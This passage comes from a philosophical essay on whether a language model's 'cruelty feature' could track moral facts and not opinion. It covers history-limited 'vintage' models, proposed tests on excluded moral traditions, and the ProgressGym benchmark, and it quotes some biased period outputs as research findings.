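Einstein escapes the dilemma because he chose general relativity partly to satisfy principles that did not come from the data he already had, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. The theory's account of starlight depends on gravitational patterns in those data, but it is not merely an accommodation of them. By contrast, the constraints on networks are generic, so nearly everything a network gets right comes from patterns in its training data. AlphaFold 2 is a partial exception because of its built-in geometry,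 but a language model's moral successes depend on the patterns in its training text.

### What a cruelty feature could be right about

Pizzochero and Ratti call an output correct only if it meets a standard that does not depend on the model. They used the marks of pathologists, who could rely on laboratory tests. No instrument measures cruelty, so any test of a cruelty feature has to use a substitute, such as later opinion, the opinion of another society, or events that are not moral judgments. Each substitute gives different evidence about whether the feature tracks the wrongness of an act, the deliberate infliction of suffering, or people's opinions.

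They also distinguish kinds of novelty that don't require pure prediction. A network may connect inputs with outputs where no theory does, offer a rival to an existing theory, or improve on one. A feature that sorted acts by cues no moral philosopher had mentioned would be novel in one of these ways and worth studying, but its novelty would not make it right.

### Old text and later moral change

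One test follows directly from Lakatos's account. Owain Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, proposes training models only on text from before some date and testing them on later events and inventions. Several groups have now built such history-limited models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one with 13 billion parameters, which they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. To see how well it anticipates the future, they measured its surprise at short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events:

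surprise = −log₂ *P*(description) / length in bytes

Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to the description. Surprise increased after the cutoff, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

A moral version would need a list of practices that researchers fix in advance. Suppose historians name 20 practices that most writers accepted before the cutoff, 10 of which later generations condemned as cruel. Researchers then rank the 20 by how strongly descriptions of them activate the model's cruelty feature. A random ranking would place at least 8 of the 10 condemned practices in the top half only about once in 87 attempts, so that result would be evidence that the feature tracks something other than majority opinion before the cutoff. It might still track a minority opinion, because campaigners against flogging and slavery were publishing long before they won,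 and the model may have learned from them. Researchers could test this by removing the campaigners' writings and training the model again.

No study seems to have looked inside a history-limited model for such a feature. The evidence so far concerns what these models write and mostly fits the view that they reproduce the opinions of their period. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, asked Talkie and GPT-5.5 to complete sentences about 12 topics, including contraception, the death penalty and marriage between people of different races. The two models took opposite sides on 10 of them. Talkie's answers about striking a misbehaving child fell on both sides, and the one the researchers used called it "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". The researchers chose contested topics, some because public opinion on them had changed so much,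 so the models would probably disagree less over moral questions in general.

They also compared Talkie with the oldest available Gallup polls, which date from after its cutoff. It agreed with the majority on 5 of 8 topics. A coin toss would do at least that well 36 per cent of the time, so this does not show that Talkie reflects the opinions of its period or predicts later ones. Yakura and colleagues warn that such a model cannot establish what people of the time believed. One reason is that it learned from people who could publish, and victims of cruelty wrote few of those books. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes the characters Talkie tends to produce as physicians, journalists and gentlemen, often from London.

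*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports a worse example from models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers prompted one model with a phrase about the "Jewish question" in Galicia, it produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The researchers present this text as a single sample of what a prompt can elicit, and a neutral opening led a larger model to write a birth notice. Still, the hostile text is what we would expect if the model had learned the prejudices of its sources along with their language.

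A positive result would also count only if the model had not learned the answer from text written after its cutoff date. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, both of which postdate its cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, filtered their 54 billion tokens more strictly, yet their model could describe the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to library catalogues that date a journal by the year it first appeared, which let later volumes through the filter. Leaked facts are fairly easy to detect by asking about events, but Luo and colleagues point out that leaked values are much harder to detect. In a moral test, a few leaked pages on civil rights could supply the answers. Instruction tuning can also introduce later values. Levine and colleagues used Claude, a present-day model, to judge Talkie's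 replies during training, so a moral test should use the version without instruction tuning.

### Moral traditions left out of training

On Zahar and Worrall's account, a prediction can be novel even if the fact it predicts was already known, so researchers could leave an entire moral tradition out of training and test the model on it. The materials for such a test are starting to become available. Luo and colleagues' model was trained almost entirely on books from Harvard's library, most of them American or British, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model whose knowledge stops at 1840.

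Researchers could train separate models on texts from different moral traditions, then check whether a model trained on writers who approved of a practice such as judicial torture still groups it with cruel acts. It should if its cruelty feature tracks the deliberate infliction of suffering rather than the writers' opinions. The result would be novel because the model was built without the verdicts of the tradition that condemned the practice. A shared human psychology could still explain the result without any moral fact.

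Existing comparisons between languages are much weaker tests, because a single model usually learns from all the languages at once. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports models' scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in six languages. Care scored fairly high in most of them, while the other foundations varied considerably. In Hindi, for example, Sanctity rose relative to the rest. We would expect this if concern about suffering were more widely shared than concern about purity. But the paper uses the questionnaire only to supplement its analysis of the models' actual decisions, and translating questions cannot replace training separate models. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that training mainly on English text skews models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that this bias may persist in multilingual models.

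### Training with little moral language

Researchers could also keep opinion out of a model's construction by deleting words such as "cruel", "wicked" and "shameful" from the training text, along with sentences that condemn or praise, and leaving the accounts of what people did. They would then give the trained model a few labelled examples and have it sort new ones. If it grouped a boy burning a cat with a guard tormenting a prisoner, and separated both from a surgeon's incision and a landslide, it would have found the category without having been trained on anyone's verdicts.

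Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale, but two experiments suggest that it is feasible. For instruction tuning, Luo and colleagues used a program to reject any answer containing a word that was neither in a historical source passage nor on a short list of function words. So researchers can restrict vocabulary strictly, at least in a small data set. Levine and colleagues gave models that had never read about digital computers a few examples of code and asked them to write new programs. One model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All of the successful programs were this simple, but they show that a few examples can draw out an ability that the training text gave no direct practice in.

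If the moral experiment failed, the result would be hard to interpret. Deleting judgments also deletes much of what writers say about motives, since words like "spitefully" both describe and condemn, and the model might no longer be able to tell malice from accident. Success would also be ambiguous, because writers choose which details to record, and an author who disapproves of a beating may describe the blood at greater length. Even if researchers ruled this out, the result would support the claim that the feature tracks deliberately inflicted suffering, but leave open whether this is what makes an act wrong.

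### Desertion, unrest and regret

Predictions about non-moral facts come closest to being checkable by an independent measurement. Records can show whether a crew deserted or a province rebelled, regardless of whether anyone thought the captain or governor cruel. Railton's account of injustice implies that neglecting people's interests creates a potential for unrest before opinion changes. This can be tested by giving a history-limited model accounts of two ships or two provinces and measuring the probability it assigns to what happened next.

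The test should also establish whether the model's predictions depend on the cruelty feature. Suppose the model reads about a ship with frequent floggings and gives a probability of 0.10 to the sentence "half the crew deserted". With the cruelty feature disabled, the probability falls to 0.05, so the sentence's surprisal rises from 3.3 to 4.3 bits. If this happened across many voyages after the cutoff, and disabling a feature for condemnation had a smaller effect, the results would count strongly against the opinion hypothesis. However, the model's training text would have included earlier desertions, so Pizzochero and Ratti would say that it had mostly learned an old pattern and applied it to new ships. That objection hardly affects the comparison between the two features, since both were learned from the same text.

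Researchers could apply the same test to regret, which is more personal. They could collect memoirs by people who did something their society praised, such as carrying out a harsh sentence, and ask the model whether the writer later regretted it. A feature that tracks the victim's suffering might predict regret where a feature for public approval would predict pride. But regret is partly a person's moral opinion of themselves. Novels and sermons also often describe remorse, so a model could predict it from knowing how such stories usually end.

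Neither test seems to have a published result for a moral feature. Levine and colleagues and Luo and colleagues scored their models on thousands of later events, but they sorted the events by date, not by whether anyone had been wronged, so only some of the data for a first attempt already exist. Success would suggest that the feature tracks deliberately inflicted suffering rather than opinion, and a moral sceptic could accept that.

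### Why predicting opinion is not enough

Predicting later moral change would be the most striking success, but also the one anti-realists can most easily explain. They reply that predicting what people will come to believe does not show that those beliefs are true. A tailor who correctly forecast skirt lengths for fifty years would understand fashion remarkably well, but we would not conclude that there is a correct length for skirts.

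Moral opinion has also followed trends that someone could extrapolate. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) used word vectors from texts of different periods to track changing moral attitudes to slavery and democracy. In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals, and the environment*, Leach et al. (2023) found that words for moral concern became more closely associated with words for people, animals and the environment during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A forecaster who extended that trend would have anticipated a good deal of later moral change. On Musgrave's account, a network's predictive success is novel only if it goes beyond what the trend implies.

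*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this comparison. It includes a model for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first and represents each model's values by scores on 19 dimensions. In one test, an algorithm receives the values of successive centuries and must adjust an AI system to approximate the values of later ones. Some algorithms only follow the latest values, and others extrapolate. With one training method, the best extrapolating algorithm scored 29.5 and the best follower 23.3. With another, the follower was slightly ahead, 31.7 to 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. Their historical models are also modern Llama 3 models further trained on old text, so even the thirteenth-century one started with some information about later centuries.

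The scoring illustrates the anti-realist's point. Qiu and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about which direction is better, and measure progress by closeness to later values. A system trained on text up to 1900 could have scored well by anticipating the enthusiasm for compulsory sterilisation that spread through many countries over the following decades. Its prediction would have been accurate, but most people now think the opinion it predicted was wrong. To exclude such cases, the realist has to say which later opinions were improvements. Present opinion cannot settle this, because it is only the latest stage of the trend.

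A realist might look instead at which changes in moral opinion last. Support for compulsory sterilisation collapsed, whereas few societies have gone back to defending slavery. If a feature trained on early text predicted the lasting changes and not the temporary ones, the realist could say that opinion returns to the moral truth after straying from it, much as measurements scatter around a true value. This would be a better test than predicting opinion at a single date. But the sceptic could explain this too. Sterilisation and slavery both injured people who objected to them, and opinions that require ignoring large numbers of injured people may be hard to sustain once those people can vote, publish and go to court.
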